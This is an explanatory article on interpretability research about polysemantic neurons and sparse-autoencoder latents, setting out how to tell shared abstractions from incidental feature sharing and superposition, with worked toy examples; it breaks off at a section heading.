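# Telling shared abstractions from incidental feature sharing in neural networks

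## Neurons, directions and dictionary units that respond to several concepts

A polysemantic unit is a part of a neural network that responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. A unit is anything inside a network that a researcher can read as one number: a single neuron, a direction in the space of the network's activations, or an entry in a dictionary learned by a second network. A concept is a property of inputs that a person can name, such as "is about cars" or "starts with S". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, have found polysemantic units in image models and language models, but they disagree about why such units exist. The unit may respond to something the concepts have in common, or the network may represent unrelated concepts in the same unit, either because this saves room or by chance.

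Much of the recent argument concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers and uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token.

### What a neuron reads and writes

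Each layer of a transformer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, so the vector at each position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the total after layer i as

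rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the attention block, mᵢ is the output of the MLP, and r₀ is the token's starting vector.

The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. In the simplest kind of MLP, each neuron multiplies the incoming vector x, number by number, with a fixed input vector u and sums the results. This sum, the dot product u · x, is large when x points roughly the same way as u. An activation function such as ReLU then turns negative sums into zero, giving a single number called the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies a second fixed vector, its output vector w, by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the input can change only how much of w the neuron adds.

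Many recent language models, Llama and Gemma among them, use gated neurons, which have a third vector, the gate g. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the arithmetic:

activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

Swish leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero. The product with g therefore works as a switch, while the product with u sets the size and the sign. Suppose g · x is 4 and u · x is 3. Swish(4) is about 3.93, the activation is about 11.8, and the neuron adds 11.8 times w. If u · x is −3 instead, the activation is −11.8 and the neuron subtracts the same amount. (For slightly negative inputs Swish is slightly negative too, so a gate that is not quite shut lets through a weak activation with the sign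 reversed.)

A gated neuron thus has two ends, which can have different roles because the texts that drive its activation up differ from those that drive it down. Cammarata calls these ends "poles" and counts them separately in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire.

Which texts make a neuron fire and which vector it adds are also separate facts about it. Gerstner and Schütze compared input and output weights in 12 language models. In the early and middle layers they found many neurons that add back much the same direction they detect, while later layers tended towards neurons that remove it. Other neurons detect one thing and write another. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns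 the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this through its negative activations, by adding −w. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the neuron's inputs would suspect that it mixes password cracking with scripture, but it makes the same contribution in both prompts.

### Directions in activation space

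If a layer produces a thousand activations, they define a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a vector of length one, and a researcher reads it by taking its dot product with the current activations. A neuron is the special case where the direction lies along a coordinate axis.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that networks represent features as directions. A feature, unlike a concept, is a property that the network represents and uses, whether or not anyone has a name for it. On this view, the activations are the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. In a familiar example from word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

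Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why neurons are worth singling out from other directions. If we apply an invertible transformation to a word vector and build the inverse into the weights that come next, the model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate now means something different. The original coordinates were therefore not inherently meaningful. This doesn't work inside an MLP, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call axes of this sort a privileged basis. It gives features a reason to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

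Arora and colleagues found evidence that the difference is large in practice. They looked for small sets of units that account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates, although both describe the same block.

### One neuron, two readings

Half of the passages that most strongly activate a hypothetical neuron in a language model might be about river crossings, and the other half about dentistry.

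Suppose a neuron responds to both river bridges and dental bridges, which hold a false tooth between two real ones. It may be responding to things that span a gap. If the network represents that property and uses it in the same way in both settings, the neuron encodes a shared abstraction. But the neuron may also fire just as strongly on fluoride and toothache, because the network represents both dentistry and river crossings with it. This is incidental sharing, in which one unit responds to unrelated features that have no common property the network uses. The passages that activate the neuron most strongly could look much the same in both cases.

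Suppose someone watches this neuron to learn what the model is processing. If the neuron tracks things that span gaps, they could expect it to fire on a new case, such as a rope strung between two cliffs. If it merely responds to two separate subjects, they can't tell from a high value whether the text is about rivers or teeth. Such readings are becoming more important for safety, since Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* a growing concern at the AI company Anthropic that models are doing more of their thinking without putting it into words.

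*NeuronScope* (2026), a method for explaining polysemantic neurons, treats a neuron's high-activation passages as a mixture of K groups, one for each concept, and looks for a separate explanation of each group. This is a convenient way to record that a neuron responds to several concepts, but the number of groups doesn't explain why those concepts share a neuron. The same question arises for the best-known real example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

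### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons respond to several concepts, researchers can look for directions that separate those concepts better. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has its own direction and activation. The dictionary usually has more latents than the activations have dimensions. In the SAEs that Arora and colleagues tested, it had eight times as many.

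An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each latent is:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here E is a table of learned weights with one row per latent, and b and c are learned offsets. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the latents' directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

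loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the latents' activity tiny and the directions very long. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, but the goal is similarly to copy the activations accurately with few latents active at once.

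A toy example has two neurons and three latents. The latent for river crossings has direction (0.6, 0.8), the one for dentistry has (0.8, −0.6), and the one for recipes has (−1, 0). The encoder's rows are these same vectors, every offset is zero, and λ is 0.1.

| Passage | Two neurons | River latent | Dentistry latent | Recipe latent | Copy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River crossing | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (3, 4) | 0.5 |
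| Dentistry | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (4, −3) | 0.5 |
| River crossing with a recipe | (1, 4) | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | (2.28, 3.04) | 2.94 |

In the top row, the river latent's activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The dentistry latent gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, and the recipe latent gets −3, which ReLU turns into zero. The reconstruction is exact, so the whole loss is the penalty, 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first neuron's activation is 3 on the river passage and 4 on the dental one, so it would look polysemantic, but a different latent responds to each subject.

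The bottom row shows the error that can result from fitting three directions into two dimensions. Its activations are five parts river crossing plus two parts recipe, but the recipe direction points partly against the river direction. So the recipe latent does not activate, the river latent activates too weakly, and the squared error is 2.56.

The example's latents are tidy by construction. A trained SAE learns its latents, and one latent can respond to several unlike concepts, so the question of whether a unit reflects a shared abstraction or incidental sharing applies to latents as well as neurons. Using latents also doesn't always reduce the number of units needed. With an improved method for scoring each unit's influence, Arora and colleagues found sets of neurons for the subject-verb task about as small as the sets of SAE latents.

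### Inspecting and changing a unit

Inspection usually begins with top-activating examples, the passages or images in a large collection that give the unit its highest values. In feature visualization, researchers create an image and adjust it step by step to make the unit's value as high as they can. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a series of such studies from 2017 in which Olah and colleagues argued that networks contain meaningful features that people can interpret. To automate the description of a unit, researchers have a language model read the strongest examples and write a short account of them. They can test that account by asking another model to use it to predict where the unit will fire.

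Other techniques change the unit instead of observing it. In ablation, a researcher sets the unit's value to zero, or to its average over some dataset, and measures how the network's output changes. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of the unit's direction to the residual stream to change the output in a particular way. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons' own output vectors steer about as well as directions from trained methods.

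A neuron has a value on every token, and a list of its top examples omits nearly all of them. Ablation can also test how much the omitted values matter. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Strong activations therefore account for most of the neurons' effect on predictions, at least in that model, so it is reasonable to define polysemanticity by strong responses. However, a list that shows only the positive end of a neuron like the one for "John" is still incomplete.

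### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition an explanation

"Polysemantic" and "in superposition" mean different things, though writers often use them interchangeably. Polysemanticity is the observation that a unit responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. Superposition is the hypothesis that this happens because the network represents features as directions and, by letting those directions overlap, represents more features than it has dimensions. The toy SAE, with three directions in two dimensions, is a small example.

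If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes polysemanticity as "a consequence of superposition". But polysemanticity does not imply superposition, because a network can have polysemantic neurons without it in at least three ways.

The simplest cause is a tilt between the features and the neurons' axes. Without recipes, the toy example has only two features, river crossings and dentistry, at right angles to each other in two dimensions. Nothing is in superposition, but the tilt makes each neuron respond to both subjects. Rotating the coordinates separates the two features perfectly, though no rotation could separate three features in two dimensions. Training may never remove the tilt by itself. If river crossings and dentistry seldom appear in the same text,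 mixing them hurts the network's performance very little, so training only weakly favours giving each its own neuron.

Sometimes the tilt is useful. Suppose a network has to multiply two numbers, x and y. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, it can approximate the two squares and subtract one from the other. Someone who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond to both and may well dismiss them as mixtures, although each one tracks a single quantity, either the sum or the difference.

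Features also need not be directions. A neuron could represent one concept with a value near 1 and another with a value near 5, and later layers could respond differently to each. Networks probably do this a little, but it is unlikely to explain most polysemantic units, because methods that treat features as directions, such as steering, often work.

A network could also memorise items using arbitrary codes, much as a computer stores records in binary. Each neuron would be active for a large share of the items, those items would have nothing in common, and no single neuron or direction would represent anything. Known constructions tend to need weights so extreme that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, but such codes remain possible when a network must memorise a lot of data that has no pattern.

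The concepts may also belong together in a way the observer has missed. Tigges and colleagues point out that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that becomes clear once someone understands the computation they support. Gurnee and colleagues, who trace polysemanticity to superposition, concede that whether a neuron responds to exactly one feature likewise depends on what one counts as one feature.

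Researchers have not settled how much superposition real networks contain. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks trained on synthetic data, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large models, one that polysemantic neurons alone do not confirm. The amount may also differ between parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the MLP neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If so, superposition could explain why a direction in the residual stream responds to several concepts, but a polysemantic MLP neuron in the same model would need another explanation.

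## What would make an abstraction genuinely shared

Ruling out superposition does not establish that the concepts in a polysemantic unit belong together. For them to belong together, four things should be true: the inputs that activate the unit have a common property, the unit writes the same output into the network whenever it fires, later parts of the network use that output in the same way, and what we learn from some of the unit's cases carries over to new ones. Any one of these can also be true of a unit that isn't a shared abstraction.

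### A common property is easy to find

Suppose the hypothetical neuron that fires on river crossings and dentistry is a plain mixture, responding to ferries and fluoride as readily as to bridges. It is still easy to invent a single description for it. The neuron might respond to municipal services, since towns run ferries and put fluoride in the water, or to waiting rooms, where ferry passengers and dental patients both spend time. If neither description fits, "is about river crossings or dentistry" will, because it is by construction true of every passage that activates the neuron.

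Finding that two passages share a property tells us little about how similar they are. Suppose we have four passages, one each about a ferry, a ford, a toothache and a filling. If every subset of them counts as a property, whether or not English has a word for it, there are 2⁴ = 16 properties. The ferry and the ford share four of these: the one that picks out just those two, the two that add a single dental passage, and the one that picks out everything. The ferry and the toothache also share four, as does every other pair. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the general result in 1969 and named it after the ugly duckling, which by this count is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. To rank some pairs as more similar than others, we have to treat some properties as more important, and the passages alone don't determine which.

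The philosopher Jerry Fodor encountered a version of this problem in the theory of mental content, which asks what makes a thought be about one thing and not another. On a simple causal theory, a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause the symbol HORSE, but so do cows on a dark night. The symbol would therefore mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and applying it to the cow would be correct, although we would like to call it a mistake. By the same reasoning, no use of a symbol could ever be a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

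A researcher who defines a neuron's meaning by everything that makes it fire can't tell a misfire from part of that meaning. Suppose a neuron that usually fires on text about rivers also fires on text about a toothache. Either it has misfired or it means "rivers or dentistry", and a list of the inputs that make it fire is consistent with both.

Fodor's solution was to ask which link depends on the other. Cows trigger the concept HORSE only because horses do, so if horses stopped triggering it, cows would too, but horses would still trigger it if cows stopped. A similar test works for neurons. If river bridges and dental bridges both activate a neuron through one earlier feature for spanning a gap, removing that feature should eliminate both responses. In an accidental mixture, one response could disappear without affecting the other.

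The "or" description is true, so what is wrong with it? Kim (1992) asked this about pain in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*. If pain is one physical state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, why not say that it is the state of being in any one of the three? Hilary Putnam raised this possibility in 1967 but dismissed it as ad hoc without giving a reason. As Kim reads it, Fodor's case against reducing psychology to physics likewise depends on the assumption that a disjunction of unlike kinds is not itself a kind. Kim wanted an argument for that assumption.

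The argument uses the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look similar but differ in composition. Suppose geologists examine a huge number of pieces of jade, find that all are green, and then discover that all were jadeite. They would still expect the next piece of jadeite to be green, but they would no longer have grounds to expect the same of nephrite. Philosophers call a category projectible if observing something in some of its members gives us reason to expect it in the rest. Jadeite is projectible and jade isn't, even though all pieces of jade share the property of being jade.

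Kim concluded that psychological categories would fail as scientific kinds if they were as mixed as jade, but McClamrock rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. Whoever is right about psychology, the lesson for neurons depends on which properties we want to project from one case to another. Chemical findings about jadeite don't carry over to nephrite, but "is called jade" does, and "sells well in jewellers' shops" might. A category can therefore support one sort of inference and be useless for another.

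### The same output from unrelated inputs

An MLP neuron almost automatically writes the same thing every time, because the input can change only how much of the output vector w the neuron adds. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". This is as true of a neuron that responds to a random mixture of rivers and teeth as of one that tracks things spanning a gap. An SAE latent also has a fixed direction, but the SAE's design fixes it, so we learn even less about the network from it.

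The exception is that a gated neuron can add w for one concept and subtract it for another. The two concepts might still be opposite ends of one property, as hot and cold are for temperature, but that needs evidence, so it is safer to consider them separately.

A fixed vector is more informative when we know what it does to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes "John" for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is one example from a wider census. Shone and Dunlap found that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the vector it adds is always −w.

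At its last step, the model scores each token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's vector. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neuron's activation is −11.8 and the dot product of w with the vector for "John" is −0.2. The neuron then adds (−11.8) × (−0.2) = 2.36 to the score of "John". If we ignore the later layers and the rescaling before the last step, this multiplies the odds of "John" against any token whose score the neuron doesn't change by e^2.36, or about 10.6. The calculation is the same whether the prompt was about passwords or the Bible.

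Whether this is a shared abstraction depends on whether we judge the inputs by their subject or by what comes next. Their subjects have no meaningful property in common, but both inputs call for the name John as the next word. Cammarata reports a similar case, a neuron for the *Titanic* that also had some apparently unrelated functions. In many of these, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to follow, which the labelling tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

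How the neuron arrives at "John" matters. By layer 28, earlier layers may already have computed that the answer is John and written this into the residual stream in the same form for both prompts. The inputs would then share a property that the network itself represents, and the neuron would pass it on. Alternatively, the neuron may match two separate patterns, one for password tools and one for evangelists, and merge them only in its output. A researcher could distinguish these cases by checking which parts of the incoming vector drive the neuron in each prompt. Tigges and colleagues take a similar approach. They trace which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later neurons use its output, and treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary.

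The neuron passes the test of constant output because it adds −w and promotes the same token in both prompts. It also passes the test of later use for the direct route from −w to the token scores. The indirect route is less certain, because a neuron in one of the last layers could combine −w with the subject of the prompt and respond in only one of the two prompts.

As with jade, whether what we learn from one case applies to the other depends on what we are trying to generalize. If the neuron represents "the answer is John", it should also fire when a prompt asks for the king who sealed Magna Carta or the Beatle who wrote "Imagine". If it fires for neither, it is closer to a lookup table with two entries. Any abstraction the neuron represents is about the name, which is all the two Johns have in common, so nothing we learn about hacking from the password prompt will help with the Gospel.

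### The same use by later layers

Two concepts can have the same output vector and still lead to different results, because later neurons read more than one thing at a time. Suppose the mixed river-and-dentistry neuron contributes an amount a along its output vector. Other neurons write an amount r when the scene is outdoors and an amount m when it involves a mouth. One later neuron promotes "ferry" and another promotes "filling":

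ferry neuron = ReLU(a + r − 1.5)

filling neuron = ReLU(a + m − 1.5)

In a river passage, a and r are 1 and m is 0. The ferry neuron gets 0.5, and the filling neuron gets −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. In a dental passage, the values of r and m are swapped, and so are the outputs of these two neurons. The first neuron writes the same thing in both passages, but the network uses it for two unrelated purposes.

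A neuron that tracks things spanning a gap might raise the probability of "abutment", which means the support at the end of a bridge in engineering and the tooth that holds up a bridge in dentistry. The same property would then have the same effect in both subjects. The neuron's effects don't all have to be identical, since it could also help to promote "toll" in engineering and "crown" in dentistry. But it should play some role in both that we can describe without listing the subjects. Researchers can look for this role with interchange interventions, in which they move a unit's value from one input to another and check whether the output changes as predicted.

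The use has to help with each concept as well as being the same for each, because the network may be making a mistake. Suppose the mixed neuron raises the probability of "ferry" in every passage that activates it, and nothing later in the network corrects this in dental passages. The use is then the same for both subjects, but it improves the network's predictions about rivers and worsens them about teeth. The error might survive training if it is small and dental passages are rare. The disjunction problem made this kind of misfire hard to define, but we can use the network's prediction loss as a standard. If responding to dentistry makes predictions less accurate, "a river neuron with a fault" is a better description than "a neuron for rivers or dentistry".

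In the opposite case, inputs look unrelated but the network has a good reason to treat them alike. This is easiest to see where researchers built the data themselves. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained small transformers on boards of 8 × 8 or 10 × 10 tokens. Each board had a uniform background and one or more objects from a fixed set of ten. To make each object, they picked tokens at random and placed them in a fixed arrangement. In some datasets, one position in an object could hold any of several tokens, much as the eyes of a face can be open or shut. They then hid part of each board and trained the network to fill it in.

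The tokens of one object had nothing in common except that they belonged to that object. In the middle of the network, the vectors for related tokens moved close together, which let later layers apply the same computation to all of them. The networks also filled in boards they had not seen in training. Ferry and colleagues manipulated these intermediate representations directly and found that the networks relied on them to decide what to fill in. An observer who judged the tokens only by how they looked would have called this a mixture, because the real property they shared was a fact about how the boards were made. In such experiments the researchers know the true structure of the data, which nobody knows for the text that language models learn from. The results also concern regions of activation space, not single neurons.

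### What carries over to new cases

Neuroscientists can measure whether a representation generalizes to new conditions. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys performing a task with two contexts. The monkeys had to infer the current context because no cue on the screen indicated it. To find out which variables the brain represented abstractly, the researchers trained a linear classifier, called a decoder, on neural activity from some of the task's conditions and tested it on conditions they had left out. The decoder's accuracy on the left-out conditions is called cross-condition generalization performance.

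Four points in a plane can show how this works. Each axis is the activity of one neuron. A and B are the two values of the variable we care about, and 1 and 2 are the contexts. In the bridge example, A could be passages about something that doesn't span a gap and B passages about something that does, with rivers as context 1 and dentistry as context 2.

| Layout | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 | Trained and tested in context 2 | Trained in context 1, tested in context 2 |
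|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Exchanged | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 100% | 0% |

In context 1, A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0). The natural boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, so the decoder calls everything to the left A and everything to the right B. In the parallel layout this is also right in context 2, where A2 is on the left and B2 on the right. In the exchanged layout those two points have swapped places, so the decoder gets both of them wrong. The information is still there, and a decoder trained in context 2 would score 100% with the same line and the labels reversed. But what we learned about A and B in one context is false in the other. (A score near 50% would mean that the first context tells us nothing about the second, while 0% means that it actively misleads us.)

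*The shape of our thoughts*, an article presenting this research, lists two related measures. The parallelism score compares the step from A to B in the two contexts. In the parallel layout both steps are (1, 0), so their cosine is 1. In the exchanged layout the second step is (−1, 0), so the cosine is −1. Shattering dimensionality concerns how many groupings of the conditions a decoder can learn. Four points can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and in both layouts a straight line can separate two of the three, so the number of groupings a decoder can learn does not determine whether it carries over from one context to the other.

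Training the decoder on both contexts at once can hide the problem. If the exchanged layout had a third neuron whose activity was 0.5 for B and 0 for A in both contexts, a decoder trained on all four points could read this neuron alone and score 100%. A decoder trained only in context 1 would rely mostly on the first neuron, where A and B differ more, and would still get both points in context 2 wrong. Good accuracy on a mixed test set therefore doesn't show that the decoder found something common to both contexts.

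The third neuron would pass the cross-condition test on its own, so to test a single unit, we should run the test on that unit only. Suppose our bridge neuron has an activation of 8 for river bridges and 1 for ferries, and we set a threshold at 4.5. If its activation is 7 for dental bridges and 1 for fillings, the same threshold separates those too. A neuron that merely responds to both subjects would have an activation of about 8 for all four, so no threshold could separate bridges from the rest, even within one subject.

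Sharing can be partial, because a representation can carry some information over from one context to another and still keep the contexts apart. Bernardi and colleagues found that monkeys' brains represented several variables in an abstract format at once while keeping the activity high-dimensional, and that simulated neural networks did much the same.

A unit can pass this test in two ways without being the abstraction we took it for. First, it may respond to a shallower property that both contexts happen to share. Our bridge neuron would pass if it simply responded to the word "bridge", so the new cases should include a rope between two cliffs, and the word "bridge" in a passage about the card game. Second, the researcher's decoder may find a property in the activations that later layers don't use. The decoder can then detect the property in both contexts even though it has no effect in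 the network, and only evidence that the network uses the property can rule this out.

### Units that respond to a relation

Two concepts that activate the same unit may share a property, or they may share only the unit. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes a third possibility, that the unit computes how the two concepts relate. A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" might compute something like "fashionable", while "late" with "meeting" might give "problematic". On this view, some of the apparent mixing in networks is computation, and a method that separates the two concepts would discard that computation.

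The proposal makes a prediction that we can check with four kinds of text: with neither concept, with "late" only, with "party" only, and with both. The quantity to measure is the interaction:

interaction = both − late only − party only + neither

Suppose the neuron's activation is 0 when neither concept is present, 5 for "late" alone, 4 for "party" alone and 9 for both. The interaction is 9 − 5 − 4 + 0 = 0, so the neuron is just adding two responses. If the activations are instead 0, 1, 1 and 9, the interaction is 7, and the neuron responds mainly to the combination. Many neurons are called polysemantic because they fire strongly on each concept separately, but we wouldn't expect a neuron for fashionable lateness to fire on a delayed train. The proposal therefore has difficulty explaining polysemantic neurons in general.

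A large interaction between two words doesn't prove that a neuron represents the relation between them. If "late" and "party" each contribute 2 and the neuron needs more than 3 to fire, it will fire only when both are present, and so it would for any two unrelated words with the same contributions. To show that the neuron represents the relation, we would want it to fire on "turned up an hour into the gala", which contains neither word, and not on "late for the party conference vote", which contains both but isn't about arriving late to a social event. Activating the neuron artificially should also make the model more likely to produce words such as "fashionably".

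Claflin ran a similar test on learned latents, with formality and emotion in place of lateness and parties. The test used an SAE with 50,000 latents, trained on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. A second component learned to predict what the SAE's reconstruction left out, using combinations of latents, and another SAE broke that component down into 7,500 latents. Claflin picked a latent that was especially sensitive to whether a text was formal or casual and emotional or neutral, then set it to different values. The effect on the scores of words such as "therefore", "devastated", "yeah" and "totally" depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). A comparison latent had no such effect.

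This is modest evidence that some latents have effects that don't simply add up. It is a single result for one hand-picked latent, and the strongest natural examples for latents of this type were words like "that" and closing brackets, which don't suggest any relation. In the same setup, the second component removed only about 23% of the error in the SAE's copy, and 95.5% of that correction came from the part that adds up separate contributions. Little of the correction was therefore a relation in this sense, and the rest of the error remains unexplained. The idea is still worth testing on neurons, where a two-by-two design takes little compute.

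### Comparing the readings

One more case falls between a shared abstraction and incidental sharing. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then extended to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is clearly related to the one before, but the first and last have no property in common. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. What we learn from "diy" may well apply to "do it yourself", but what we learn from other words containing "iy" probably won't.

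The table lists the result we should expect on each criterion if an interpretation is correct. For gated neurons, the table applies separately to the positive and negative ends.

| Reading | Common property of the inputs | Same output | Same later use | Carries over to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abstraction (things that span a gap) | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it helps with every concept | Yes, even to a rope between cliffs |
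| Incidental sharing (rivers and dentistry) | Only a contrived one | Yes, because the output vector is fixed | No, or the same use causes errors | No |
| Shared output (the "John" neuron) | Not the subject, only the word to come | Yes | Yes on the direct route to the token scores | To other Johns, if it represents the name; not to the subjects |
| Recursive generalization ("iy" to "do it yourself") | Between neighbours, not between the ends | Yes | Can change along the chain | To nearby cases |
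| Relation ("late" and "party") | In the combination, not in either concept alone | Yes | Yes, if later layers use the relation | To new wordings of the relation |

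## Superposition and chance: how unrelated features come to share a unit

Unrelated features can end up in one unit because a network has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, or because two features happened to start on the same neuron and the training loss did not favor separating them. Researchers have produced both kinds of sharing in networks small enough to check by hand, where we know for certain that the sharing is incidental. We never know this for certain in a language model.

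### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues studied the shortage of space with a network that only has to copy its input. The input x lists the values of n features. The network compresses it to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, and b is a list of learned offsets. The researchers generated the feature values themselves, setting each to zero most of the time and otherwise drawing it uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which multiplies its squared error in the loss.

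The smallest case has two features, say river crossings and dentistry, and one dimension. Suppose both are equally important, each is active with probability p independently of the other, and the offsets are zero. The network can give rivers a weight of 1 and dentistry a weight of 0, which preserves the river value exactly and loses dentistry. Or it can use weights of 1 and −1, so that h is the river value minus the dentistry value. ReLU(h) then recovers rivers, and ReLU(−h) recovers dentistry.

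If rivers are at 0.8 and dentistry is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is right. If dentistry is at 0.6 and rivers are absent, h is −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6, which is also right. The trouble comes when both are present. Then h is 0.2, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, and each is too low by 0.6, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3 on average, and they occur on a fraction p² of inputs. Dropping dentistry costs its average square, also 1/3, on every input that contains it:

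cost of sharing = p²/3

cost of dropping dentistry = p/3

At p = 0.01 these are about 0.000033 and 0.0033, so sharing is 100 times cheaper.

This slightly overstates the error from dropping, because a network that ignores dentistry can still use its offset to output dentistry's average value, p/2, every time. That lowers the error to p/3 − p²/4. The difference hardly matters at p = 0.01, but with it included, sharing with these weights is worse than dropping once p exceeds 4/7.

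Whether sharing reduces the loss also depends on how important each feature is. If rivers have importance 1 and dentistry has importance I, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6 when they share a unit and Ip/3 when dentistry is dropped (again with zero offsets). Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 2I/(1 + I), which is 0.18 for I = 0.1 but only 0.002 for I = 0.001. When dentistry matters very little, the benefit of representing it is smaller than the harm to rivers unless p is very small. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity and found abrupt changes between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension with another and giving it a dimension of its own.

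Packing works here only because the ReLU removes the unwanted negative value. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version in which each feature is either on or off. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout approaches 100% as they become rarer. So a network may represent a concept even if a linear readout of it works poorly.

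### Five features in two dimensions

The network of Elhage and colleagues arranges five equally important and rare enough features in two dimensions as a regular pentagon, with neighboring features 72° apart. The table shows the dot product of h with each feature's direction, before the offset and the ReLU, when the directions have length one and every active feature has a value of 1.

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
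|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When only A is present, the ReLU removes the negative values but leaves 0.31 on each of A's neighbours. A negative offset can remove these as well, but it also weakens A, which longer direction vectors can make up for. With an offset of −0.45 and vectors of length 1.2, the network outputs almost exactly 1 for A and 0 for everything else. But if A's value is 0.5, the network outputs only 0.27 for it. Training therefore has to balance interference against errors on weak features.

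The result is worse in the bottom row, where A and C are present and B is not. B still has the highest value, because the directions of A and C add up to a vector that points along B. After the offset and the stretching, only B remains in the network's reconstruction of the input. This error is tolerable only if A and C seldom appear together.

Features in larger toy networks formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues said this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly peculiar to their model.

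The compressed layer in this model has no activation function, so its coordinates aren't neurons in the usual sense. In a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, the network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When they were sparser, some neurons represented a mixture, many of them with a large weight on one primary feature and small weights on several others. The top-activating examples of such a neuron would nearly all show the primary feature, and the others would appear only at lower activations. Superposition can therefore occur even when a neuron's strongest examples look related.

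### Which features get a whole dimension

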